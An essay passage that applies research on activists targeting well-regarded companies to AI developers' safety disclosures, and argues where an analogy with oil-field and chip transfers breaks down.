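Size and reputation each mattered, so reputation wasn't just a proxy for size. Bartley told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that a company makes a poor target if few people know it and it "hasn't promised to make the world a better place". In the same article, Brayden King, who studies activism, said activists sometimes ignore the worst companies because those companies have invested little in their image.

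In *Good Firms, Good Targets* (2012), King and Mary-Hunter McDonnell tested whether a good reputation protects a company from boycotts or makes it a more attractive target. They found that a company was more likely to face a boycott if it had a better reputation, and also if it had announced more socially responsible activities in the previous six months. Gilad (2013), who reviewed the study in Jotwell, was not very surprised by the first result, because researchers already knew that activists pick visible, well-regarded companies to give their campaigns more impact. She found the second result more troubling.

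This second result is the closest thing to evidence from any industry that professing care attracts pressure. But it has other possible explanations. Gilad suggests that activists may notice when a company's announcements don't match its conduct. A company that expects a boycott may also rush out good news beforehand, in which case the expected boycott caused the announcements. Her review gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so we can't tell from it how much extra risk a responsible company runs.

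Activists also have reasons to target companies that resist their demands. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue in *Taking Aim*, a study of 300 large firms over fifteen years, that activists prefer the companies that have given in most readily to past demands and those that have resisted hardest, and give the least attention to companies in between. If so, Anthropic and xAI would both make good targets, for opposite reasons, and a developer that wanted to avoid being targeted would publish about as much as its competitors.

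Bartley found in earlier work that the sweatshop campaigns reduced sales at specialized clothing and shoe brands and temporarily lowered share prices. That supports the claim that pressure burdens its targets, but it doesn't show that shoppers moved to brands with worse factories. The research is also about activists, who need a target that cares what the public thinks. A regulator can compel a company that doesn't care, so these findings do little to explain why the FTC sent its first demands for documents to OpenAI and Anthropic.

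### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

When Shell sells an oil field, the buyer gets the wells, the oil and usually the workers. All of the production moves at once, so the displacement rate is close to 1. Frontier AI work isn't transferred as a package like this. If Anthropic canceled a large training run under pressure, no rival would automatically be able to do it instead. The rival would need more chips, people who know how to use them, and investors willing to pay for both, all of which are scarce.

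The sale of Character.AI's platform is the nearest AI equivalent to an oil-field sale, though the company had already stopped building its own foundation models. A frontier developer could in principle sell a model, but unlike an oil company selling a field, it could keep a copy. If it did, the sale would add a second developer instead of replacing the first.

The motive also differs, which makes deliberate transfers less likely in AI than in oil. An oil company that sells a dirty field looks cleaner because its emissions fall and its ratings rise. A developer that handed a dangerous model to a less careful company would get no such credit and would strengthen a competitor.

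Another difference is that child abuse reports are mostly about crimes that users committed, while an AI developer's system card describes faults in its own product. People may reasonably blame a company more for those faults than for its users' crimes. The oil-field comparison is also imperfect, because anyone with the right satellite data can check whether an oil field's new owner is flaring more gas, but outsiders can't see a training run.

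Chips are the part of frontier AI work most like an oil field, because they can change hands. If a developer under pressure gave up a data center, another company could start training there within months. The country would have as many chips as before, so the new tenant's precautions would matter a great deal. A developer that kept its chips and used them for safety testing, as OpenAI says it partly did during its August pause, would leave no chips for another company to take over.
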